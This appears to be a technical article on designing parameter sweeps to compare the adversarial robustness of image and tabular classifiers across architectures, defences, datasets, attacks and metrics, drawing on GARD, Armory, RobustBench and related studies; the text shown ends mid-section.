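# Parameter Sweeps for Adversarial Robustness: Testing Architectures, Augmentations, Defences, Datasets and Attacks in One Testbed

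## What a robustness sweep compares, and the terms it uses

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. An input altered in this way is an adversarial example. The best-known one comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). It is a photograph of a panda with an added pattern too faint for a person to see, which GoogLeNet, a strong image classifier of the time, labelled a gibbon. Engineers can try to prevent this by choosing a different network architecture, training on altered images, or adding an inference defence, which protects the model while it is in use. A robustness sweep tests many combinations of these choices under one protocol, on several datasets and against several attacks, to find out which choices make a model harder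 to fool and whether they still do so when the other conditions change.

The attacks are older than deep learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces them to work on spam filters in 2004 and earlier, and dates the first gradient-based attacks on neural networks to 2013. Goodfellow and colleagues then introduced a one-step attack fast enough to use during training. Multi-step attacks became dominant after 2017, and since 2020 the usual test has been AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool.

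### Threat models and budgets

A robustness figure means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) splits the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). For images, the capability is usually defined by a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm.

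CIFAR-10 is a standard set of colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 255. The ℓ∞ norm of a change to an image is the largest change to any single number. A budget of 8/255 in that norm lets the attacker move every number by up to eight levels, which most people would not notice. A value of 100, for example, may end up anywhere from 92 to 108.

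A linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, shows most clearly why such small changes can have a large effect. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that if the attacker moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by ε times the average weight size times the number of inputs. If the average weight size is 0.01, moving one value by 8/255 shifts the output by about 0.0003, and moving all 3,072 values shifts it by nearly 1. They argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

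The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. A common CIFAR-10 budget in this norm is 0.5, with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An attacker could use this budget by changing every value by about 2.3 levels on the original 0–255 scale, or by changing a single value by 127 levels. The second change exceeds the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. A change of eight levels everywhere meets the ℓ∞ budget but has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, well over 0.5. Each budget allows changes that the other does not, so a model that resists attacks in one norm may still fail in the other.

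Real attackers use stickers and odd camera angles and need not keep their changes within a norm bound. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm-bounded threat models are "highly limited", but argue that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under realistic ones. Passing a norm-bounded test is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than failing one is of vulnerability.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the attacker's knowledge

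Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a stated attack at a stated budget. The software package of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, includes an example with fifty images and a budget of 8/255. The model classifies 46 of the unmodified images correctly, so its clean accuracy is 92%. It classifies 29 correctly after a simple attack, so its robust accuracy is 58%. After a stronger attack it classifies 27 correctly, or 54%.

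The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the attacker's intended outcome. In this example it is 19 out of 46, or 41%. Subtracting robust accuracy from 100% gives a higher figure, 46%, because it also counts the four images the model got wrong before the attack. It is not always clear which calculation a published figure uses.

Measured robust accuracy fell from 58% to 54% with no change to the model. Finding the true worst-case accuracy would require searching every permitted change to the input, which is usually intractable, so the measured figure is an upper bound that a better attack may lower.

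An ordinary network has almost no robustness at this budget. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard in April 2026, a normally trained model scores 94.78% clean and 0.0% robust, while the top entry scores 93.68% and 73.71%. The top entry loses only about one point of clean accuracy, but it is a much larger network and was trained on 300 million extra synthetic images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 robust models with undefended ones of the same or a similar architecture. The average loss of clean accuracy ranged from 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2 attacks to 17.5 points on the 100-class CIFAR-100 under ℓ∞ attacks. Where a figure for exactly the same architecture was available, the range was 4.0 to 14.0 points.

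Measured robustness also depends heavily on what the attacker knows. Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attack as one made with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data, and a black-box attack as one made with little or no knowledge, perhaps only the ability to submit inputs and read the answers. Grey-box attacks lie between. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested one CIFAR-10 model against the same seven-step attack with different amounts of attacker knowledge. The model's accuracy was 87.3% on clean images and 50.0% when the attacker had access to the model itself. Accuracy was 64.2% when the altered images were built on a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when the copy had been trained only on clean images. Reporting only the last figure would make the model look almost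 unaffected by the attack.

### Projected gradient descent

The attack in that experiment was projected gradient descent (PGD), which is also the engine of most robust training. It repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x^t$ the altered image after $t$ steps, $y$ the correct label, and $\theta$ the model's weights. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each value in the image, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss, and sgn keeps only its sign. The step size is $\alpha$. $S$ is the set of changes that the budget allows, and the projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ moves the image back to the nearest permitted one whenever a step exceeds the budget.

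For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with a budget of 8 levels and seven steps of 2. A value that starts at 100 and whose gradient stays positive goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The fifth step takes it to 110, and the projection puts it back to 108. In practice, the attack starts from a random point inside the budget. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues is the same attack with a single step of size ε. Taking several steps lets the attacker recompute the gradient along the way, which matters because the loss of a deep network curves.

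### What adversarial training and TRADES trade off

Adversarial training means training on inputs that an attack has altered during training itself. In the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the permitted change $\delta$ that increases the loss most, which PGD solves approximately. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem of adjusting the weights to minimise the loss on those worst cases, averaged over the data (the $\mathbb{E}$). Clean images have no separate term and count only because a model that gets the worst permitted version right also gets the original right. The trainer therefore gives up clean accuracy in return for worst-case accuracy, and can adjust this trade-off only by changing the budget.

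TRADES adds a dial. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from the fact that a model can fail under attack in two ways. It may be wrong on the original image, or it may be right but so close to the boundary between two classes that a permitted change carries the image across. They give each failure its own term:

$$\min_{f}\; \mathbb{E}\left[L(f(X),Y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{X' \in B(X,\varepsilon)} L(f(X), f(X'))\right]$$

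Here $f(X)$ is the model's output on a clean image $X$ with label $Y$, and $B(X,\varepsilon)$ is the set of images within the budget $\varepsilon$ of $X$. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second rewards giving the same answer on $X$ and on $X'$, the image in $B(X,\varepsilon)$ that changes the output most. The second term does not use the label, so a model can satisfy it while being consistently wrong. The weight $1/\lambda$ (β in much later work) sets how much consistency counts. A large enough weight favours a model that gives the same answer for every image, which makes it impossible to fool but useless as a classifier.

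Zhang and colleagues varied $1/\lambda$ on CIFAR-10. Raising it from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18 points, from 26.5% to 44.7%, and lowered clean accuracy by about 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by only 6 more points and lowered clean accuracy by another 5.

### Factors, cells and interactions

Unlike that experiment, which varied one thing, a sweep varies several. Its terms come from experimental design. A factor is a thing that varies, such as the attack, and a level is one of its values. A cell is a combination of one level from each factor, and a sweep runs many cells under one protocol.

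The smallest useful grid has two factors with two levels each. Zhang and colleagues also trained a larger network on CIFAR-10 at two settings of TRADES and attacked both models in several ways. Two of those attacks give this grid of robust accuracies, at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255):

| | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini–Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, 1/λ = 1 | 49.14% | 84.03% |
| TRADES, 1/λ = 6 | 56.61% | 81.24% |

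Raising $1/\lambda$ from 1 to 6 gains 7.5 points under PGD but loses 2.8 under the Carlini–Wagner attack, a different optimisation method. Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other, as it does here.

The Carlini–Wagner attack, as run in that experiment, did little damage to either model, so the right-hand column mostly repeats the ranking on clean images, where the models' accuracies were 88.64% and 84.92%. Someone who had run only that attack would have picked the less robust model.

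### Why one setting says little about the others

Strong attacks have the same problem to a lesser degree. When Zhang and colleagues raised PGD from 20 steps to 1,000, their best model's accuracy barely moved, from 56.61% to 56.43%. RobustBench lists the same model at 53.08% under AutoAttack, so running more steps of one attack was a poor substitute for using different attacks.

Changing the dataset may also change how much clean accuracy a defence loses. Raising the TRADES trade-off parameter over its whole range lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7% on CIFAR-10, but by only a quarter of a point on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because MNIST is easier. They are probably right, but the two experiments also used different networks and perturbation budgets, and only a sweep under one protocol could separate these causes. Robust accuracy also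 falls sharply on harder data. On the RobustBench leaderboards, the same training method and architecture reach 70.69% on CIFAR-10 and 42.66% on CIFAR-100.

Measured robustness also depends on the norm. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 points for ten models from the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard, which ranks them under one norm at one budget.

A sweep needs a grid because the effects of different factors don't simply add up. If they did, a researcher could change one factor at a time from a fixed baseline and add the gains. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a study of how to adapt pretrained image models for robustness, covers 40 pretrained models, 2 training objectives, 3 adaptation protocols and 6 datasets. Changing one factor at a time from a baseline would take 48 runs. The full grid takes 40 × 2 × 3 × 6 = 1,440, and testing each result on five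 kinds of input, including clean images, brings the total to 7,200 measurements. A third training objective would add 720 runs.

The extra runs produced results that might not have appeared in the 48. TRADES beat standard adversarial training on convolutional and hybrid networks, but the two performed equally well on attention-based networks. Adversarially pretrained models took the top three places when the adaptation was short or changed only the last layer, but the best of them came ninth after fifty epochs of full adaptation.

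Some factors interact less strongly. In the same study, rankings under one kind of input agreed fairly well with rankings under another, with an average rank correlation of about 0.8 after full adaptation. Some columns of a large grid may therefore be redundant, though it is hard to know which before running at least part of the grid.

In the documentation for its testing software, NIST describes the problem as a "combinatorial explosion" of attacks, defences, model architectures and datasets. It observes that most evaluations cover a narrow range of conditions, but showing whether a defence carries over to other attacks, models or data requires results from the whole range. Vassilev and colleagues add that results from different papers are "routinely incomparable" because the papers differ in their assumptions and methods. Collecting individual results from separate papers is therefore no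 substitute for running a sweep.

People often confuse three kinds of software that help with this. A leaderboard, such as RobustBench, ranks finished models under one fixed threat model and test. An attack library, such as CleverHans or Foolbox, supplies attacks as functions that researchers can call on their own models. A testbed, such as NIST's Dioptra, runs combinations of interchangeable models, data, attacks and defences, and records the results.

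## Writing the test scenario

Results from a grid are comparable only if everything outside it stays fixed. The fixed part is the scenario, which consists of the task, threat model, data, metrics and baselines. Researchers should write the scenario before choosing any model or defence, because almost every defence looks good in some setting, and someone who picks the setting last can usually find one that favours their defence.

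The main worked example here is Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a four-year programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched in 2019.

### Why GARD used scenarios

In its 2019 call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, DARPA complained that most defences worked only against particular attacks. Adversarial training did better, but only against attacks in the norm used for training. The agency also objected to "simplistic measures" of robustness with little bearing on security, and to image datasets too simple to test a defence at scale.

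DARPA planned to score defences in a series of scenarios, each with its own threat model, limits on attacker and defender, and priorities among the metrics. One scenario might give heavy weight to the computation a defence needs, and another might penalise certain errors more than others. According to *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the aim was a defence that copes with the many attacks possible in a given scenario.

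Besides white-box and black-box attackers, the call for proposals lists a "blind" attacker, who knows little about the system and can't query it. Blind attacks matter because they bypass defences that only hide the model. Physical attacks, such as stickers on a street sign, bypass defences that protect only data already inside the system.

DARPA also barred organisations that built defences from building the testbed, and had a separate government evaluator devise the scenarios. A small research group can't copy that arrangement, but it can get some of the benefit by publishing its scenario before running any experiments.

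GARD's scenarios deliberately did not imitate any particular military system. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the programme was due to wind down in fiscal 2024 and that some of its tools had gone to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. DARPA has since started another programme, SABER, arguing that most demonstrated attacks took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model, and may not reflect real operations.

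### A digital scenario: labelling overhead photographs

GARD researchers from several organisations built a testbed called Armory, which DARPA (2021) released to the public. The documentation, Armory's *Scenarios*, describes each scenario under roughly the same headings. This is the one for RESISC-45, a set of overhead photographs:

| Item | What the scenario fixes |
|---|---|
| Task | Label the scene in real time, while a human operator watches passively or not at all |
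| Attacker's aim | Any wrong label, to evade detection, or a chosen wrong label, to divert attention |
| Attacker's access | White-box, black-box (using a substitute model or dataset) and adaptive |
| Permitted changes | One pattern for all images, not obvious at a quick glance, or a patch covering at most 25% of the image |
| Data | 45 classes of 700 images each, about 500 for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing |
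| Metrics | Accuracy (overall and per class), computing cost of attack and defence, size of the change |
| Baseline model | DenseNet-121, pretrained on ImageNet: 93% clean, 6% under the pattern, 23% under the patch |
| Baseline defence | JPEG compression: 92% clean, 40% under the pattern, 21% under the patch |

Several of these entries follow from the task. An operator may be glancing at the screen, so the change must be hard to notice at a glance. The attacker has to prepare a single pattern offline, which imitates the conditions of a physical attack.

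One entry, the perturbation budget, is too loose for a sweep. Armory's developers set no number and asked evaluators to judge for themselves what a person would notice. Two teams could follow the instructions, choose different budgets and get results that can't be compared. The speech-recognition scenario is stricter and requires the signal to stay more than 20 decibels above the added noise.

JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, raised accuracy under the pattern from 6% to 40%. The 40% is best read as an upper bound, because the evaluators used a grey-box attack, building the pattern against the undefended model and then trying it on the defended one. They did not try to get round the compression, although the scenario calls for adaptive attacks. Against the patch, JPEG compression did slightly worse than no defence.

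### Scenarios with physical patches

A printed patch is a more realistic threat than faint noise, but harder to test repeatably. *APRICOT* is a collection of over 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places. Each patch is designed to make an object detector, a model that finds and labels the objects in a picture, report an object that isn't there. The photographs include real variation in lighting, distance and angle. Because they are fixed, a researcher can use them to test whether old patches fool a new defence, but not to test new patches designed against that defence.

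Armory's DAPRICOT scenario uses green screens so that an attacker can adapt a patch to the defence without printing it. The photographs show 15 scenes, each with a blank green shape, taken at three distances, three heights and three camera angles. Software renders the patch onto the shape and matches the scene's lighting. The main metric is target success, the share of cases in which the detector reports the attacker's chosen object. In Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation*, on 100 test images, a version of PGD confined to the patch succeeded 99% of the time with or without JPEG compression. A weaker attack, Robust DPatch, succeeded 56% of the time without JPEG compression and 61% with it.

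Another group of scenarios uses CARLA, a driving simulator, to test detectors of vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights. Detectors are usually scored by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when they find the right objects in the right places. In Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations*, a patch cut the mAP of a camera-only detector from 0.79 to 0.38 on street scenes. The scenario's other metrics show what went wrong. The share of objects missed rose from 16% to 40%, and false detections rose from about 4 per image to about 43. The misclassification rate stayed at 3%, so a defence designed to stop mislabelling would have been of little use. With only 20 test images, the exact values are uncertain, but a tenfold rise in false detections is hard to dismiss.

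CARLA also shows how much depends on which changes the attacker may make. In an early version of the scenario, one detector received depth readings as well as colour, but the attacker could alter only the colour. Small patches cut the mAP of the detector with depth from 0.51 to 0.48 and that of a colour-only detector from 0.43 to 0.19, so depth looked like a strong defence. A later version of Armory's *Scenarios* lets the attacker alter both, and the strongest patch cut the mAP of a detector with depth from 0.90 to 0.50. The data and attacks also changed between the two tests, so the numbers don't measure the effect of the rule alone.

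All of these tests score only the detector, not the car's behaviour. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tested whole driving agents. It found that some attacks made the models issue wrong steering or stopping commands, but that in some agents other components, such as conventional feedback controllers or GPS-based rules, overrode those commands. A scenario therefore has to specify whether it tests the model or the whole system.

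### What results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet carry over

Most published robustness figures come from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so testing on them makes it easy to compare a new result with hundreds of earlier ones. Results don't compare well across datasets, though, partly because the perturbation budgets differ. According to Bunzel, the robust models on RobustBench average 46.7% robust accuracy on ImageNet and 32.1% on CIFAR-100, but the ImageNet attacks use half the budget, 4/255 instead of 8/255.

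Broad findings seem to carry over between datasets better than numbers do. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained 229 models on seven datasets and found that, on every dataset, training on randomly perturbed images gave almost no protection against strong attacks. The TRADES results on CIFAR-10 and MNIST showed that finer comparisons carry over less well.

Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet show little about how models perform with other sensors. In Armory's So2Sat scenario, a model classifies the local climate zone from radar and optical satellite data. The undefended model is only 58% accurate without an attack, and a patch covering 5%, 10% or 15% of the image, on either type of data, reduces accuracy to zero, with or without JPEG compression. Because every attacked cell has the same value, the grid can't be used to rank attacks or defences. A short pilot run with the baselines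 would show this early, and the researcher could then lower the attack budget until the results differ.

A reasonable choice is to use CIFAR-10 or ImageNet for comparison with published work and at least one dataset close to the intended use.

### Tables of data need validity rules

Any small change to an image's pixels still gives an image, but a small change to a record in a table can make the record invalid. A network connection, for example, has one protocol and a whole number of bytes, and an attack designed for images may produce a record with a fractional byte count and three protocols at once.

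Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, measured how an attack's success rate changes when its outputs must be valid records. They trained CatBoost, a decision-tree model, to detect network intrusions from two numerical and two categorical features. They then attacked 1,000 records with HopSkipJump, which needs only the model's predicted labels. Models usually receive a categorical feature as a row of zeros with a single 1 marking the category. The unconstrained attack changed 81.8% of the predictions, but it wrote values as high as 247,739 into columns that can hold only 0 or 1. After they repaired each attacked record by rounding whole-number features and keeping one category per feature, the attack changed 42.9% of the predictions.

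Their tool, AURORA, also discounts implausible successes. It sets a threshold $T$ for plausible distance from the original record:

$$T = 2C + \sum_{j} \left|\mathrm{median}(X_j)\right|$$

Here $C$ is the number of categorical features, and the sum runs over the numerical features $X_j$. Each category change counts as 2, because one position goes from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. In this test $T$ was about 4. Successes within the threshold count in full. If the distance exceeds the threshold by $x$, and $x$ is larger than $T$, the tool multiplies the success rate by

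$$\frac{T}{20\,(x - T/2)}$$

The unconstrained HopSkipJump records were at a distance of about 147, so $x$ was about 143 and the multiplier was about 0.0014, which reduced the 81.8% to 0.12%. The repaired records stayed at 42.9%.

AURORA then combines the results into a score from 0 to 100, where higher means more robust. In the worst case, which uses the most effective attack for each objective, the model scored 73 against unconstrained attacks and 13 against constrained ones. Silva and colleagues warn that the 73 reflects unsuitable tests and does not show that the model is robust. The warning is necessary because the discount counts an invalid attack as one the model resisted. It would be clearer to report that the attack produced no valid test.

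The gap between 73 and 13 also has two causes. The constrained set included an extra attack, A2PM, which takes the valid categories and value ranges as inputs and changed 89.2% of predictions. Without A2PM, the same formula gives the constrained set a score of about 55, so the validity rules account for 17 or 18 points of the gap and A2PM for the other 42 or so.

AURORA checks the form of each record but not the relationships between features. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of 53 studies, sorts the rules an attack should follow into three types: which features an attacker can change, which values each feature can take, and how features depend on one another. Only 13 of the studies enforced all three. A tabular scenario should list all three before anyone runs an attack, ideally with help from someone who knows how the records are produced.

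### Choosing the metric

Robust accuracy measures the worst case: a single successful change within the budget counts as a failure. Probabilistic robustness measures how often a random change causes a failure. For an input $x$ with correct label $y$, *PRBench* defines it as

$$PR(x,\gamma) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim Pr(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\,I\{f(x+\delta)=y\}\,\right]$$

The change $\delta$ is a random draw from a chosen distribution within radius $\gamma$, and $I$ equals 1 when the model's answer $f(x+\delta)$ is correct and 0 otherwise. A value of 0.99 means that 99% of random changes leave the answer correct.

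The two metrics can disagree completely. These are results for one architecture, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, with uniform random noise for the probabilistic columns:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Probabilistic robustness, γ = 0.03 | Probabilistic robustness, γ = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 47.07% |
| Random noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 70.48% |
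| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% |

At a radius of 0.03, close to the usual 8/255, the standard model withstands almost all random noise and no deliberate attack.

The adversarially trained model scores higher in every robustness column, but the probabilistic columns count only images that the model classified correctly without noise. Multiplying these scores by clean accuracy gives the chance that the model classifies an image correctly both before and after noise is added. At a noise level of 0.03, this chance is 92.6% for standard training and 83.5% for adversarial training, so the standard model is the better choice if small random noise is the only concern. At 0.12, adversarial training does better, with 79.5% against 44.6%.

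The threat model should determine which metric comes first. *PRBench* describes the probabilistic view as arguably more relevant to real applications, which is true for sensor noise and other accidents but not when someone is trying to make the model fail. An attacker can reliably produce inputs that would almost never occur by chance, and DARPA excluded general noise robustness from GARD for this reason.

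The scenario should also specify how many types of change to test. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) compared 30 defended models under several norms, including ℓ0, which counts how many values change, and ℓ1, which adds up the sizes of the changes. One model, trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together, ranked near the top under ℓ0 and ℓ1 but only 15th under ℓ∞. Rankings also shifted with the perturbation budget.

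If the attacker may choose among several types of change, an image should count as correct only when the model classifies it correctly under all of them. Averaging the separate accuracies overstates robustness. If a model scores 70% under ℓ∞ attacks and 60% under ℓ2 attacks, the average is 65%, but the share of images it classifies correctly under both is between 30% and 60%, depending on how much the failures overlap. Finding the exact share requires recording the results for each image.

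### Choosing the baselines

GARD compared each new defence with two baselines: the system with no attack and no defence, and the attacked system with an existing defence. Call the accuracy of the undefended model $N$ without an attack and $P$ under attack. Under the same attack, the existing defence gets $B$ and the new defence gets $M$. The programme's main metrics were then

$$\text{DFOM} = \frac{M-P}{N-P} \qquad\qquad \text{DIBD} = \frac{M-P}{B-P}$$

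The Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defence recovers. The Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD) is the new defence's gain relative to the existing defence's gain.

The RESISC-45 results show how much these ratios depend on the attack and the baseline. Under the universal pattern, $N$ is 93, $P$ is 6 and JPEG compression scores 40, which gives it a DFOM of 34/87, or 0.39. That would have met GARD's first-phase target of 0.3 for images, but the attack was not designed to defeat JPEG compression. The DIBD is not meaningful under the patch attack, because JPEG compression scored 21%, below the 23% with no defence. With JPEG compression as the baseline, a new defence that reached 60% would get a DIBD of 37 divided by −2, or −18.5. The results of a sweep should include the four accuracies along with any ratio.

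Papers on adversarial training often leave out $N$, the accuracy of the undefended model. *VanillaBench* adds it for 186 robust models from RobustBench, published between 2018 and 2024. Bunzel subtracts a reference accuracy from each model's clean accuracy. The references include the best published undefended model, the median one, the best one available in the year the robust model appeared, and one with a matching architecture.

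The apparent gap can double depending on which undefended model is the reference. On ImageNet, the robust models trail the best undefended model by 17.9 points on average, the median one by 9.5, and the one with the same architecture by 8.5. The last comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of the training method, while the 17.9 points also include the difference between ordinary architectures and the best available.

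Of the 184 models with an architecture match, 94 have only a proxy, a related architecture with a published undefended accuracy. For example, WideResNet-70-16 is a popular robust network with 70 layers, each 16 times the standard width. Its proxy on CIFAR-10 is the smaller WideResNet-40-8, at 95.34%. The shallower WideResNet-28-10 reaches 96.0%, so an undefended 70-16 would probably beat its proxy. The top model under ℓ2 attacks is a 70-16 with 95.51% clean accuracy, 0.17 points above its proxy, but this does not show that it became robust without losing clean accuracy.

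Proxies may also push the estimate the other way. Leaving them out lowers the average loss on CIFAR-100 by 3.5 points, but that leaves only ten of the 38 models, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the proxies. Even the exact matches rely on accuracies that other teams obtained with their own training recipes.

Bunzel leaves a uniform retraining of the undefended models to future work. A sweep can easily include this by adding standard training as another level of the training factor, with the same architecture, data and evaluation as the robust models. That adds one run for each combination of architecture and dataset, and standard training is fast. In the *PRBench* tests it took 3 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 30 for adversarial training with PGD.

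## Choosing architectures, pretraining and augmentations so that models can be compared

The training side of a sweep covers the choice between standard and adversarial training, the network's architecture, its pretraining data, the loss, and the augmentations, which are random changes to the training images. A convolutional network (CNN) slides small filters across the image, so each unit in an early layer responds only to a small region. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses attention, which lets every patch draw on every other. Hybrids combine the two. Researchers have run several large grids over these training choices since 2021, and have reached different results on whether CNNs or transformers are harder to fool. Much of the difference comes from what each grid held fixed.

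### The grids of 2021 to 2023

*Robust ART* (Tang, Gong et al., 2021) tested 49 hand-designed architectures on ImageNet, plus about 1,200 more from automated architecture search. It trained the hand-designed networks with the same settings, and separately varied more than ten training techniques on fixed architectures. Among networks of comparable size, transformers resisted adversarial attacks best, followed by MLP-Mixers (which use only fully connected layers) and then CNNs. CNNs did best on natural noise such as blur and snow. ResNeXt-101, a CNN, had the best clean accuracy and led on three of the four natural-noise datasets, but it was not in the top five under AutoAttack.

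Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*, got a less simple answer. They adversarially trained 20 architectures on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, with the same augmentation, optimiser and 100 epochs (passes through the data) for each. They then attacked every model under the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, and also recorded its worst-case accuracy across all the attacks. These are the three pairs they chose for their similar sizes:

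| Network | Parameters | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ | Worst case, all norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt (CNN) | 9.1M | 42.66% | 12.18% |
| ViT (transformer) | 9.8M | 38.00% | 29.24% |
| ResNet (CNN) | 23.5M | 45.40% | 14.32% |
| ViTAE (transformer) | 23.2M | 33.22% | 28.13% |
| DenseNet (CNN) | 1.1M | 44.02% | 19.48% |
| MLP-Mixer | 0.7M | 31.81% | 27.42% |

The CNN won every pair under the norm used in training but lost them all in the worst case. Liu and colleagues conclude that CNNs tend to overfit to the attack they train against. This is probably true of these networks, but the size of the effect depends on the budgets. Their ℓ2 budget was 1.5, three times the common 0.5, and a large budget in one norm strongly affects a worst-case score. On full ImageNet, the gap between ViT and ResNet shrank from 15 points to under five.

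Transformers also differ widely in robustness. CvT, a transformer that includes convolutions, had the lowest worst-case accuracy of the 20 architectures, at 8.76%. PVTv2, another transformer, had the highest, at 33.54%, with patches four pixels wide. When Liu and colleagues reduced the patches to a single pixel, PVTv2's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 38.18% to 46.58%, but its worst-case accuracy fell to 21.10%, almost the same as the 20.88% of a WideResNet, which is a CNN.

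Larger networks are usually more robust, so when a design also adds parameters, it is hard to tell whether the design itself caused a gain. *RobArch* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) trained more than 150 models on ImageNet and, while comparing components, kept each model close to the 26 million parameters of ResNet-50, its starting point. It screened designs with a fast one-step form of adversarial training and used full training only for the final ones.

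ResNet-50 scored 30.43% under ten-step PGD at 4/255. Splitting its convolutions into two groups raised this by 1.66 points, widening the network more slowly from stage to stage raised it by 1.61, and changing the width of its bottleneck layers raised it by 0.83. All three changes together raised it by only 0.61 points, less than any one of them alone and well below their sum of 4.1. Tuning components one at a time and then combining the best settings can therefore produce a less robust network than changing a single component.

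*Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (Jung, Lukasik and Keuper, 2023) is the most exhaustive of the early grids but the least directly useful for adversarial training. It covers NAS-Bench-201, an architecture-search benchmark in which every network repeats a small cell with six connections and five possible operations for each. That gives 5⁶ = 15,625 designs, of which 6,466 are distinct. The paper attacks all 6,466 on three datasets, for a total of 19,398 trained networks. Networks with the same parameter count ranged from 20% to 41% in mean robust accuracy, so parameter count alone doesn't determine robustness. But these networks had standard training, and the attack budgets started as small as 0.1/255. The spread therefore reflects how quickly undefended networks fail, and the same designs might rank differently after adversarial training.

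Later work has not settled whether transformers are more robust than CNNs. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) cites earlier comparisons in which transformers were not inherently more robust when both were trained the same way. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) finds that transformers are more robust, and finds no correlation between parameter count and robustness. However, it measures how much a network relies on robust frequencies in the image rather than its accuracy under attack.

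### The 2025 fine-tuning grid

All these grids used networks trained from scratch. Practitioners more often start from a backbone, a network already trained on a large general dataset, and fine-tune it on their own images. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* is the fullest study of how to make the fine-tuned models robust, with a grid of 1,440 configurations.

The 40 backbones come from 19 architectures in three size classes, with 5–10 million, 25–30 million and 80–90 million parameters. Twenty had ordinary supervised pretraining, in which the network learns from labelled images. Six had supervised pretraining on a larger dataset and then on ImageNet-1k. Five had adversarial pretraining on ImageNet-1k, and the other nine learned wholly or partly without class labels, for example by matching images to captions.

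The researchers fine-tuned each backbone with standard adversarial training and with TRADES, under three protocols. One updated the whole network for 50 epochs, another updated it for five, and the third trained only a new final layer for 50 epochs. Training used ten-step attacks at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The six datasets are small, each with between 1,020 and 6,922 training images, and cover flowers, pets, cars, aircraft, everyday objects and land seen from above. The researchers tested the models on clean images, against AutoAttack in three norms, and on images with common corruptions such as blur and snow.

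#### Convolutional networks came first, mostly because of ConvNeXt

ConvNeXt-Base, a modern convolutional network (CNN) that borrows some ideas from transformers, came first overall, with an average accuracy of 66% over the 30 combinations of dataset and test. It was pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a much larger version of ImageNet, and fine-tuned for 50 epochs with TRADES. A CNN also came first on each of the six datasets, and the study concludes that researchers should not underestimate well-tuned CNNs.

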